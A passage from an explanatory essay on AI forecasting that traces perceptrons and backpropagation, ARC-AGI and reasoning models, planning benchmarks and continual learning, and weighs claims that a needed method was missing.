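| 1, 1 | 0 | a + b ≤ t |

The two middle rows imply that a + b is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b is greater than t, which contradicts the last row.

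One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes a network with a "hidden" unit that switches on only when both inputs are 1. It does this if both its weights are 1 and its threshold is 1.5. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and gives each input a weight of 1 and the hidden unit a weight of −2. Its totals for the input pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 1, 1 and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it gives the right answer for all four.

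Somebody had to choose those weights by hand. When a layered machine makes a mistake, the trainer knows what the output unit should have done but not what the hidden units should have. In a 1961 review that Olazaran quotes, J. K. Hawkins wrote that layered machines could compute any logical function but nobody had discovered a general way to teach the intermediate layers. Nils Nilsson, who worked on similar machines at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), wrote much the same in 1965.

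### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) analysed machines with a layer of fixed detectors, each reading part of an image, and one output unit with adjustable weights. Such a machine can compute exclusive-or if one detector reads both inputs, so the common claim that they proved otherwise is slightly wrong. They proved that at least one detector must read the whole image, however large, for the machine to tell whether the number of black points is odd or even. They also proved that some detectors must read more points as the image grows for the machine to tell whether a figure is in one piece, and that on a grid of 100 by 100 they must read many hundreds.

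If each detector covers only a small area, the machine cannot tell whether a figure is connected, for the same reason it cannot compute exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert drew a long figure in which each end can take two forms. The figure is in one piece if exactly one end has changed, and in separate pieces if neither or both have. Changing either end alone must therefore raise the output unit's total above the threshold. No detector covers both ends, so changing both adds the two increases and raises the total even further. The machine then wrongly classifies the figure as being in one piece.

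These theorems are correct. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in 1970 that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either, but this objection is only about how much the result matters.

Minsky and Papert had much less to say about machines with several trainable layers. They pointed out that if each unit takes input from only a limited number of others, the whole machine's output can depend on only a limited number of points. With three layers and ten connections per unit, for example, that number is at most 1,000. Without that restriction, they had no theorem, only "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", in a passage Quotewise reproduces. They considered it an important research problem to explain or reject this judgment, and allowed that somebody might discover a powerful theorem about learning in such machines.

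They reasoned partly from missing methods. According to another passage on Quotewise, they had not found, "by thinking or by studying the literature", any other really interesting kind of multilayered machine closely related to the perceptron. They also knew of many failures. They estimated that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons and similar devices, which usually worked well on very simple problems but got much worse as the problems became harder.

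The human brain was an existence proof of a sort, since it is a network of fairly simple units that learns. Minsky and Papert replied that a brain starts with a lot of structure and takes years to become a general learner. This was a fair reason to doubt that a randomly wired machine would learn much, but no reason to think that nobody could train a well-designed one.

O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls their judgment "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". That seems harsh, since they labelled it a guess and asked others to test it.

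### How backpropagation works

Backpropagation calculates how much each weight in a layered network contributes to an error, so that every weight can be changed slightly to reduce it. It needs units whose output varies smoothly. A threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect and doesn't show which direction would reduce the error. Networks in the 1980s instead used a curve called a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1 as a unit's total input s increases. When the output is h, the curve's slope is h(1 − h).

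An example network has one input, one hidden sigmoid unit, and an output equal to the hidden unit's value multiplied by a weight. The input is 1, the first weight is 0, the second weight is 4, and the correct output is 1.

1. Run the network forwards. The hidden unit's total is 1 × 0 = 0, so its value is 0.5. The output is 4 × 0.5 = 2, which is 1 too high.
2. Measure the error as half the square of the difference, which is 0.5. If the output rises slightly, this error increases 1 times as fast, because its rate of change equals the difference.
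3. Find the rate for the second weight. Raising that weight raises the output 0.5 times as fast, so the error's rate is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
4. Go back a layer. Raising the hidden unit's value increases the error at a rate of 1 × 4 = 4. The sigmoid's slope is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the input is 1, so the rate for the first weight is 4 × 0.25 × 1 = 1.
5. Subtract a tenth of each rate from its weight. The first weight becomes −0.1 and the second 3.95.

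The output is now about 1.88 instead of 2. Training repeats these steps over many examples. Nobody has to know the correct value for the hidden unit, because step 4 calculates which way it should move.

Each layer's rates come from those of the next layer, so a single backward pass gives the rates for all the weights. Without this shortcut, one would have to nudge each weight separately and rerun the network each time. NETtalk, a mid-1980s network that learned to pronounce English text, had 18,629 weights, so every update would have needed more than 18,000 runs.

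### Who had the method, and when

The researcher Liu writes in an online history of backpropagation that the method only slightly generalises one that control theorists already knew in the 1950s. They used it to find the best way to steer something over time, by working backwards from where it ended up. The later dates in the table come mostly from Liu and Naskrecki's *Historical Context and Timeline*.

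| Date | Who | What they had | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s and 1960s | Control theorists | A closely related backward calculation | Widely used, but in another field |
| 1967 | Shun'ichi Amari | Gradual training of networks with several layers | Few people followed it up |
| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa | The general algorithm, for tracing rounding errors | A master's thesis in Finnish that hardly anyone cited before the 2010s |
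| 1971 to 1974 | Paul Werbos | The algorithm, which he later applied to neural networks | A doctoral thesis, then years of trouble getting published |
| 1982 to 1986 | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams | The algorithm, with experiments on neural networks | Wide adoption |

Only the first two rows were in print when Minsky and Papert searched the literature. They could have read Amari's paper, which had appeared in an American engineering journal, but it proposed a method without showing a network that had learned something impressive. The control theorists' work was easy to find but hard to recognise as relevant, because it was about vehicles and used different terms. Searching under the right name would not have helped either, because it would have led to Rosenblatt's 1962 "back-propagating error-correction procedure", which relied on rough rules of thumb and worked poorly.

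The retrieval chance, r, was therefore low. Suppose there was a 70% chance that someone would have found a training method by 1969 if one existed, and a 95% chance that they would have published it. If r was 0.95, not having seen a method should lower a 50% prior that one existed to 27%. If r was 0.1, it should lower it only to 48%. Minsky and Papert knew the perceptron literature as well as anyone, which probably made an r of 0.95 seem natural, but most of the relevant papers were outside that literature.

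After 1974 r was even more clearly the problem, because a complete method sat in a university library. The publication chance, u, was also lower than usual. Liu says that Werbos tried repeatedly to publish the method and did not succeed until about 1982. Rumelhart did not know of Werbos's work when he found the method that year. He later said that perhaps he and his colleagues should have searched harder for earlier versions, but they had not known there were any.

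### Why the people building networks did not find it

Researchers who needed a training method also failed to invent one, though some tried hard. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University already trained single-layer machines by reducing the square of the error step by step, which is what backpropagation does for several layers. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried" to train two layers. In a later interview that Liu quotes, he explained that backpropagation would not have worked with their units, which had sharp thresholds, and that nobody knew about smooth ones at the time.

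That is not quite right, since Rosenblatt's 1962 book has a section on units with continuous outputs. Liu finds it puzzling that nobody put the pieces together, and thinks bad luck is the most likely explanation. His next guess is that researchers copied real neurons, which they believed either fire or do not. If so, the hundred groups made far fewer than a hundred independent attempts. Their failures were good evidence that threshold units are hard to train in layers, but weak evidence about smooth units.

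Even people who heard of backpropagation did not always see its value. When Rumelhart described it to Hinton in 1982, Hinton said it would fail because, if all the weights started out equal, the hidden units would never become different from one another. Starting with random weights avoids this. He also expected training to get stuck at settings that no small change could improve, though much better ones existed. Hinton spent more than a year on a rival method before he returned to backpropagation, and then none of his students would program it. Rumelhart had doubts too, and in 1983 he decided at the last minute to give a talk about something else. Terrence Sejnowski, who worked with Hinton on the rival method, tried backpropagation and found it about ten times faster than the rival method.

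So r can be low even among people who find and understand a method. The 1986 paper in Nature probably succeeded, unlike the earlier work, because it included experiments and its readers were already interested in neural networks.

### How much *Perceptrons* caused the decline

In the usual account, Minsky and Papert's book stopped research on neural networks for more than a decade. Knight, a computer scientist, writes that the research came to "a virtual halt" in the 1970s, when the networks under study were shown to be very weak. Olazaran's interviews and documents suggest that much of the decline came earlier. Widrow's group moved to other work around 1965, partly because it could not train several layers and partly because its single-layer method was proving very useful in antennas and telephone lines. At SRI, money for the neural network project was running out by 1965 or 1966, and the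 researchers decided to build a robot controlled by symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and descriptions of the world.

Widrow and the SRI researchers were recalling events from more than twenty years before, but Hawkins and Nilsson had described the training problem in print at the time. Minsky and Papert's book cannot have caused departures that happened three or four years before it came out, but its arguments could have had some influence, because the two had been circulating them for years and Minsky had advised SRI. Olazaran calls the book the "last push". Rosenblatt was the main person left to answer it, but he could not get money for a large project in the later 1960s, and he died in 1971.

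The book may have done more to keep new people out. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines how people came to believe that Minsky and Papert had shown neural networks to be a dead end. It attributes this belief to the rise of symbolic AI, whose supporters gained control over funding and benefited from the belief. People thus came to treat a guess about multilayer machines as if it had been proved, like the theorems about single-layer ones. But Rumelhart read the book and concluded that somebody had to work out how to train more than one layer.

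According to Liu, Minsky joked in 1994 that *Perceptrons* had become like the Necronomicon, an imaginary book of magic that people cite but never read. He and Papert had added a prologue and an epilogue to the 1988 edition to explain what they thought readers had missed. They argued that work on perceptrons had already stalled for lack of theory, and that the new successes with backpropagation were on small problems and might not carry over to large ones. Papert's 1988 essay *One AI or Many?* mocked the standard history as a romantic story with "fairytale resonances" in which he had been given a part. Bottou (2017), who wrote the foreword to a later reissue, thinks that whether the book killed the research is the wrong question, and that a more interesting one is what Minsky and Papert understood that other researchers had missed.

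### The wait for data and computers

Minsky and Papert's worry about scale was reasonable. In 1969 they had warned against experiments that ignore problems which appear only when a small model is scaled up to a useful size, and backpropagation had such a problem. Each time an error signal passes back through a sigmoid unit, the method multiplies it by the sigmoid's slope, which is never more than 0.25. If the weights are about 1, ten layers of single units shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its original size, so the early layers hardly learn. If the weights are too large, the signal can grow out of control.

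For about two decades after 1986, most networks therefore had only one or two hidden layers. Many researchers preferred to design features by hand and train a simpler system on those features. From 2006, several groups found better ways to set the starting weights, so that signals neither vanished nor exploded. They also replaced the sigmoid with a unit whose slope is 1 whenever its total input is positive.

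Networks also needed far more examples and much faster computers. In 2012 a network with eight trained layers won the main competition for recognising objects in photographs, with an error rate of about 15% against 26% for the next best entry. It had about 60 million weights, over 3,000 times as many as NETtalk, and it learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took nearly a week on two graphics processors. Nobody could have done this in 1986, although the central training method was much the same.

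Cheap computing also changed what researchers believed about the method. Hinton had feared that training would get stuck, but this turned out to matter much less in large networks, where training usually reaches settings almost as good as the best ones. Researchers could hardly have discovered this with the small networks they could train in the 1980s.

A method for training deep networks was known in 1990, so anyone who claimed then that such networks were impossible because nobody knew how to train them would have been wrong. But knowing the method gave little indication of when they would arrive, and a forecast of five years would have been too early. A better forecast would have required estimates of how much data and computing the method needed, and of how quickly both were becoming available.

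## ARC-AGI and reasoning models: a benchmark said to be beyond known methods

In June 2024 the organisers of ARC Prize, a competition to write programs that solve visual puzzles, announced that progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) had stalled. They defined AGI as a system that can learn new skills efficiently and solve unfamiliar problems. People solve most of the puzzles without practice, but the best program solved only about a third. Six months later an OpenAI model, trained by a method the company had not published, solved more than three quarters of them.

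### The puzzles

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, released the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, as a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems. Each task is a puzzle that shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, drawing the answer from scratch. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong. In one puzzle, the rule is to move a red shape until it touches a blue one. In others, it is to complete a symmetrical pattern, continue a line that bounces off obstacles, or pick out the shape that appears most often.

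Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence if its developers can produce that skill with enough training data. He therefore wanted puzzles that nobody could practise for, so he gave each one its own rule, kept some of them private, and required only knowledge that young children have, such as that objects persist and can be counted.

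Chollet wrote that, as far as he knew, no existing machine-learning technique could approach these puzzles. But he did not think they were impossible for machines. People could solve them, which showed that they had solutions, and he suggested having a computer search for a short program that turns the first grid of every example into the second.

### Slow scores up to mid-2024

The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of short programs. No entry based on deep learning scored above 1%, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored zero on a public set. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) that the best score had reached only 33% by early 2024. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored 5%.

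Chollet and Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize on 11 June 2024 with more than $1 million in prizes. In the announcement, the organisers argued that progress had stalled (ARC Prize, 2024). They said that language models memorised patterns of reasoning and reapplied them, and that larger models would still be unable to learn new skills. That would take new architectures or algorithms that could learn while working on a problem. They noted that models soon matched people on most other benchmarks, but progress on ARC-AGI was slowing. They also complained that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their methods and that most researchers had turned to language models. They concluded that "no one knows how to build AGI".

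Their last two complaints weaken that conclusion. If the laboratories kept their methods secret, the organisers could not tell whether a laboratory already had the missing idea. They thought it highly unlikely that a single laboratory would reach AGI alone, but a laboratory could find a way to solve the puzzles without reaching AGI. And if most researchers were working on something else, the discovery chance, d, was low. The prizes in earlier competitions were also small, at $20,000 in 2020 and $100,000 in each of 2022 and 2023.

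Scores rose quickly once there was more money. According to ARC Prize's *3-Month Update* (2024), the best score went from 34% to 46% in three months, and by November it had reached 55.5%. Much of the gain came from test-time training, in which a program adjusts a language model's weights on the examples in each puzzle before answering it. A team called MindsAI had been doing this since 2023.

After the 2024 competition, ARC Prize (2024) wrote that the benchmark had survived five months of intense scrutiny, which it called "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". This is an argument from missing methods, and few such arguments are based on a search as well documented as this one, in which 1,430 teams submitted 17,789 entries.

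But the rules limited which solutions could win. An entry had to run on one graphics processor in under 12 hours without internet access, about $10 of computing. Winners also had to publish their code. MindsAI had the highest score but chose not to publish, so it won nothing. The unclaimed prize was good evidence that nobody had a cheap solution they were willing to publish, but weak evidence that no expensive or secret solution existed.

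The organisers' own report described a possible but expensive method. Ryan Greenblatt had used GPT-4o to write thousands of programs for each puzzle, tested them on the examples, and scored 43% on a second leaderboard with looser rules. Chollet and colleagues estimated that a similar approach with about 100 million programs per puzzle could reach 85%, the score needed for the main prize, at a cost of several million dollars.

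### Training a model to reason at length

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Earlier models could do this when asked, and developers had trained some on worked solutions written by people. Reasoning models also learn from their own attempts through reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek explained how it did this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

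1. Take a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text, and give it a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question or a coding exercise.
2. Have it write 16 separate attempts, each with its reasoning first and its answer afterwards.
3. Reward each attempt for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. Nobody scores the reasoning itself.
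4. Subtract the average reward of the 16 attempts from each reward and divide by their standard deviation.
5. Change the model's weights slightly, so that attempts with a positive result become more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, which may be one reason it did not produce strong results with earlier, weaker models.

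DeepSeek repeated these steps 10,400 times, with 32 problems each time. According to a later revision of the paper, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and it began to check earlier steps, although DeepSeek had not taught it to. It also tended to mix English and Chinese. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training.

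### From the first reports to a published recipe

| Date | Event | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Reuters reports on an OpenAI project called Q* | Some staff thought it was a breakthrough |
| July 2024 | Reuters reports that the project is now called Strawberry | It involved a special kind of training after the usual kind |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases a preview of o1 | The approach works, and what it is in outline |
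| 20 December 2024 | ARC Prize publishes scores for o3 | The approach works on ARC puzzles too |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes its paper on R1 | A full description of one way to do it |

The first report, which Hetzner (2023) described in Fortune, relied on two anonymous sources, and a reader could reasonably have given it little weight. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) quoted a source who called Strawberry's workings "a tightly kept secret even within OpenAI". Another source compared Strawberry to a method that Stanford researchers had developed in 2022, in which a model repeatedly creates its own training data. So, as with backpropagation, something close to the method was already known, but few people could have known how well it would work.

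Two days later, Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) pointed out that eight months of rumours had led only to GPT-4o, and placed human reasoning "somewhere on the horizon". OpenAI released o1 two months later. Metz (2024) confirmed that it was the model OpenAI had called Strawberry internally.

OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 solved 74% of the AIME problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. It said it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and that o1 did better with more training and more time to think. But it did not say what problems it used in training or how it rewarded the answers. It also hid o1's full reasoning from users, partly for "competitive advantage".

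The release of o1 came close to proving that the approach could work, and it showed other laboratories roughly what to try, but nobody outside OpenAI had its method. DeepSeek published its own method four months after the release, though it may have started work before o1 came out.

The delay was therefore at least four months, or about 14 counting from the first report of Q*. The longer figure is less certain, because OpenAI may not yet have had a method that worked well in November 2023. Both are short compared with the three years in which only GCHQ had a usable form of public-key cryptography. But when the organisers of ARC Prize declared in June 2024 that progress had stalled, the first report of Q* was almost seven months old, and o1 was three months away.

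### What o3's score cost

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. Each attempt used roughly 55,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The six-attempt run cost about $26 per puzzle and the 1,024-attempt run about $4,560, while paying a person cost about $5. The model costs are approximate because ARC Prize has since revised them. The higher score exceeded the 85% target but could not win the prize, which required low running costs and published code.

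OpenAI had also trained this version on three quarters of the public training puzzles. Chollet's original rules allowed that, and the test puzzles were different. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the gain over GPT-4o came from practice on the format. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version.

ARC Prize called the result a surprise and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". It also took o3 as confirmation that new ideas were necessary, since no amount of extra computing would have got GPT-4 to the same score. The organisers had been largely right about this in June, as nobody had reached a high score simply by enlarging the older kind of language model. But because they had not seen the necessary idea themselves, they had assumed that nobody else had either.

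ARC Prize guessed that o3 searched among many possible chains of reasoning, with a second model to judge them, and that it depended on reasoning examples labelled by experts. DeepSeek's first model learned to reason without such a search or such examples, but o3 may have used both, so DeepSeek's paper does not explain how OpenAI achieved its ARC scores.

### Papers on what language models cannot do

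Researchers also tested language models on planning during this period. Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, involves rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave a range of models 600 of these problems, each with three to five blocks. The best ordinary language model solved 62.6%. When the researchers disguised the same problems by renaming the objects and actions, every ordinary model solved less than 5%, which suggested that the models were recalling familiar text more than planning.

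They also tested o1-preview in the week after its release. It solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which had up to 20 blocks. When they gave it problems with no solution, it identified 27% as unsolvable but usually produced a plan that could not work. A conventional planning program solved all 600 original problems in about a quarter of a second each.

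*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder problems, including stacks of up to 477 blocks. The researchers wrote 360 new problems in eight areas, such as transport and moving crates around a warehouse, and had a program check every plan. The table includes newer models from a 2026 revision of the paper.

| System | Solved, plain (of 360) | Solved, disguised (of 360) |
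|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

"Language models cannot plan" is therefore no longer true as a general statement. The narrower claim that ordinary language models plan badly has held up better. GPT-4.1, which was not a reasoning model, solved hardly any of the problems even though it came out seven months after o1-preview. Valmeekam and colleagues had made this distinction, but many people who repeated their conclusion did not.

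Some of the other limits remain. Disguising the problems still lowers the scores, though by only 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model could often recognise a familiar puzzle, such as Sokoban, under its disguise, but this does not explain its strong result. In the four areas it never recognised, it lost only seven of its 141 solutions. Conventional planners still do much better in some areas, cost far less to run, and have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest possible plan.

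*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple in June 2025, attracted more attention. The researchers gave models puzzles, such as moving a stack of discs between pegs, that could be made harder by adding pieces. On easy versions, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models and used fewer words. On medium ones, reasoning models did better. On the hardest, both kinds scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues called this a fundamental limitation that reasoning models only postpone.

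*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) soon replied that some answers were too long for the models to write out, and that some of the puzzles had no solution. (Its human author thanks the language model Claude Opus for "doing the bulk of the writing".) Failing to solve an impossible puzzle is no evidence about a model's reasoning, but neither objection applies to failures on solvable puzzles with answers short enough to write out.

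In those cases, accuracy can fall to zero for a simpler reason than a limit on reasoning. The disc puzzle takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves with N discs, so ten discs take 1,023 moves and 13 take 8,191. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish the first puzzle without a mistake in 36% of attempts, and the second in about 0.03%. Its accuracy would seem to collapse even though it was equally good at every move. A model that makes fewer mistakes would fail later, and recent models can manage long sequences. Corrêa and colleagues found that they produced several valid plans of more than 200 steps, including one of 1,729. None of this affects the finding that ordinary models do as well on easy problems with less computation.

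Researchers in 2023 had also found that language models asked to review their own reasoning, without being told whether it was right, often changed correct answers to wrong ones. DeepSeek's training largely avoided this problem by using feedback on which attempts were right to teach the model habits of checking that it could later use without feedback. The 2023 finding was good evidence about the models of that time, but it did not rule out training models to check their work.

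Claims of this kind also go out of date before people hear that they have. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, quotes a May 2025 New York Times article that said scientists had no hard evidence that current technology could recognise irony. According to the page, results from 2024 had already shown that models often could. If so, the newspaper missed public evidence, and the mistake was in the retrieval chance, r.

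### ARC scores up to September 2026

After o3, Knoop and Chollet (2025), in *ARC Prize Foundation*, wrote that there was "much more work to do to reach AGI". In March 2025 they released a harder set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. The target for the main prize was again 85% (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). A third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, followed in March 2026. It is interactive, and the test-taker has to learn how an unfamiliar environment works by acting in it and observing the results.

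| Benchmark | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Best competition entry | 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | June 2024 | Best competition entry | 34% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | Early version of o3 | 75.7% and 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Best models | about 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | OpenAI's own table | 95.0% |
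| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |

These scores come from different sets of puzzles and very different budgets. The 24% in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), for example, cost $0.20 per puzzle. The cost of top scores has also fallen steeply. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google's model scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.52 per puzzle, almost 9,000 times less than o3's best run.

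GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest major model, has a second ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9% from the same day. The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test, shows it the current situation and passes on its actions. The ARC Prize Foundation explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that its standard harness is the same for every company. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view as its record of the game grows. The foundation uses the 62.7% from the standard harness to compare models. But the 99.9% is more relevant to whether any existing system can do these tasks, because a model and its harness together are a method.

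The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. It had said much the same about o3. In 2024 it proposed that AGI will have arrived once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. High scores on three benchmarks do not meet that standard, because someone may still devise a fourth made up of such tasks.

The scores are also weaker evidence of general learning than they would have been in 2019. Chollet wanted a test for which developers could not generate practice material. But researchers trained programs for the 2024 competition on as many as 400,000 artificial ARC-like puzzles, and the winners in 2025 also relied heavily on artificial data. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much data of this kind they used to train their commercial models.

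### How much the laboratories publish

Chollet and colleagues wrote in 2024 that industry laboratories no longer published most of their frontier research. They gave no count, and as campaigners for open research they had reason to emphasise the problem, but the examples support them. ARC Prize noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 contained no technical details, and that Google's report on Gemini did not explain how the model handled very long texts. OpenAI released o1 and o3 without publishing how it had made them, and Valmeekam and colleagues could only guess at how o1 worked. DeepSeek is the main exception. Open research does continue, and ARC Prize received 90 papers in 2025, up from 47 the year before, but most entrants are not the companies with the largest models.

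The publication chance, u, is therefore low for any one laboratory, but it rises when several have the same method, because only one of them has to publish. If four laboratories have the method and each independently has a 20% chance of publishing it within a year, the chance that at least one publishes is 59%. With d at 0.8 and r at 0.95, a year of silence would lower a 50% prior to 46% if only one laboratory could have found the method, and to about 36% if four would have. Competition of this kind may be why the recipe for reasoning models came out so soon after o1.

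Companies sell access to their models, so they are much more willing to show what the models can do than to explain how. The lack of a working system is therefore better evidence than the lack of a paper that nobody knows how to do something, though companies also release systems some time after finding the method. OpenAI released o1 ten months after the first report of Q*, and a forecaster who had waited for a product would have been wrong during that time.

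## Continual learning: a method said to be missing in 2025 and 2026

Reasoning models can work on a problem for hours, but their weights normally stay fixed after training, so they don't learn from the work they do for customers. Continual learning is the ability to keep improving from experience while in use, without losing older skills. Since 2025 several well-known people have argued that language models lack this ability and that nobody knows how to give it to them. Some conclude that the models will not replace human workers soon.

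### How a network loses what it knew

Suppose a network multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. We have trained it to output 2 for the inputs (1, 1), and both its weights are 1. We then train it to output 3 for (1, 0). Because the second input is 0, the second weight has no effect on the error, so training only raises the first weight, to 3. The network now gets the new example right, but it outputs 4 instead of 2 for (1, 1).

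Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The network could have given both right answers with weights of 3 and −1, and alternating between the two examples would have produced those weights. Training on the new example alone did nothing to preserve the old answer. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989, after a network that had learned to add one to numbers lost the skill while learning to add two.

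The usual remedy is to keep the old examples and mix them with the new ones, which takes more storage and computing as they pile up. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) describes a case at the engineering company Bosch, where machines can produce too much sensor data to keep. The models had to handle 25 product configurations over five years. Continual learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as retraining on the new data alone. So continual learning already works for some narrow prediction tasks, and the dispute is about general models that would learn a job as people do.

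### Who says it is missing, and how strongly

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made the argument in an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to use language models for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated their work five out of ten, and it did not improve, whereas his human editors noticed small things and became very good. He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing better instructions for the next one.

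Patel wrote that there was "no obvious way to slot in online, continuous learning" to current models. Because this method was missing, he doubted that anyone would solve the problem within a few years, but he still gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Seven years seemed long enough to him, since OpenAI's first GPT model had come out only seven years earlier.

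Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, gave a similar forecast in October 2025 in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy*. He called the remaining problems "tractable" but thought they would take about a decade. When Patel asked why a decade and not one year or fifty, Karpathy said it was an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field. He also thinks language models lack a step that people have. In his account, people build up a record of events during the day, and during sleep the brain turns some of it into lasting changes. A language model has a record in the text of its context window, but it has no process for working through that text and storing the result in its weights.

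Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to language models themselves. He argues in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (September 2025) that a system can learn from experience only if it gets feedback on whether it did well. In his view, a language model in conversation has no goal, so no reply is the right one and it has nothing to learn from. He adds that the model does not change when it gets an unexpected reply. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, points out that models trained by reinforcement learning do have a goal when they solve mathematics problems. Sutton answers that mathematics involves computing consequences, while the behaviour of the physical world has to be discovered.

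That reply leaves out a lot of office work. A program can check a spreadsheet or a piece of code almost as easily as a proof, but a video editor may get only vague feedback from viewers, weeks later. Sutton's objection is strongest for jobs like the video editor's.

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has long said that language models lack persistent memory and an understanding of the physical world. He wants to replace them with networks that predict what will happen next in abstract terms, without predicting every word or pixel. He sees continual learning as only one of several gaps in language models.

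Patel and Karpathy say that continual learning will not come soon, and Sutton and LeCun say that it will not come from the current kind of language model. None of them says that it is impossible outright, which would be hard to defend because people and other mammals learn this way all their lives.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, accepts that the ability is missing but expects a shorter wait. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he listed continuous learning among the unsolved problems. He thinks these must be solved to reach human-level AI, which he now expects within two or three years.

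### Experiments on language models

Several groups published partial methods in 2025. Researchers at MIT built a system called SEAL that writes its own training material. It reads a passage, writes out facts that follow from it, trains on them, and then answers questions without seeing the passage. The researchers taught the model to write more useful material by rewarding the versions that led to better answers. A model with seven billion weights then answered 47% of questions correctly, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passages alone. But when it studied one passage after another, its scores on questions about the earlier ones fell.

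A team at Meta dealt with forgetting more directly. It gave a model a large table of memory slots, of which each word uses only a few. To teach the model a new fact, the team changed only the slots that the fact used much more than ordinary text did. When the model learned a set of new facts in the ordinary way, its score on unrelated questions dropped by 89%. With the memory slots, the score dropped by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well. The model had only about 1.3 billion weights.

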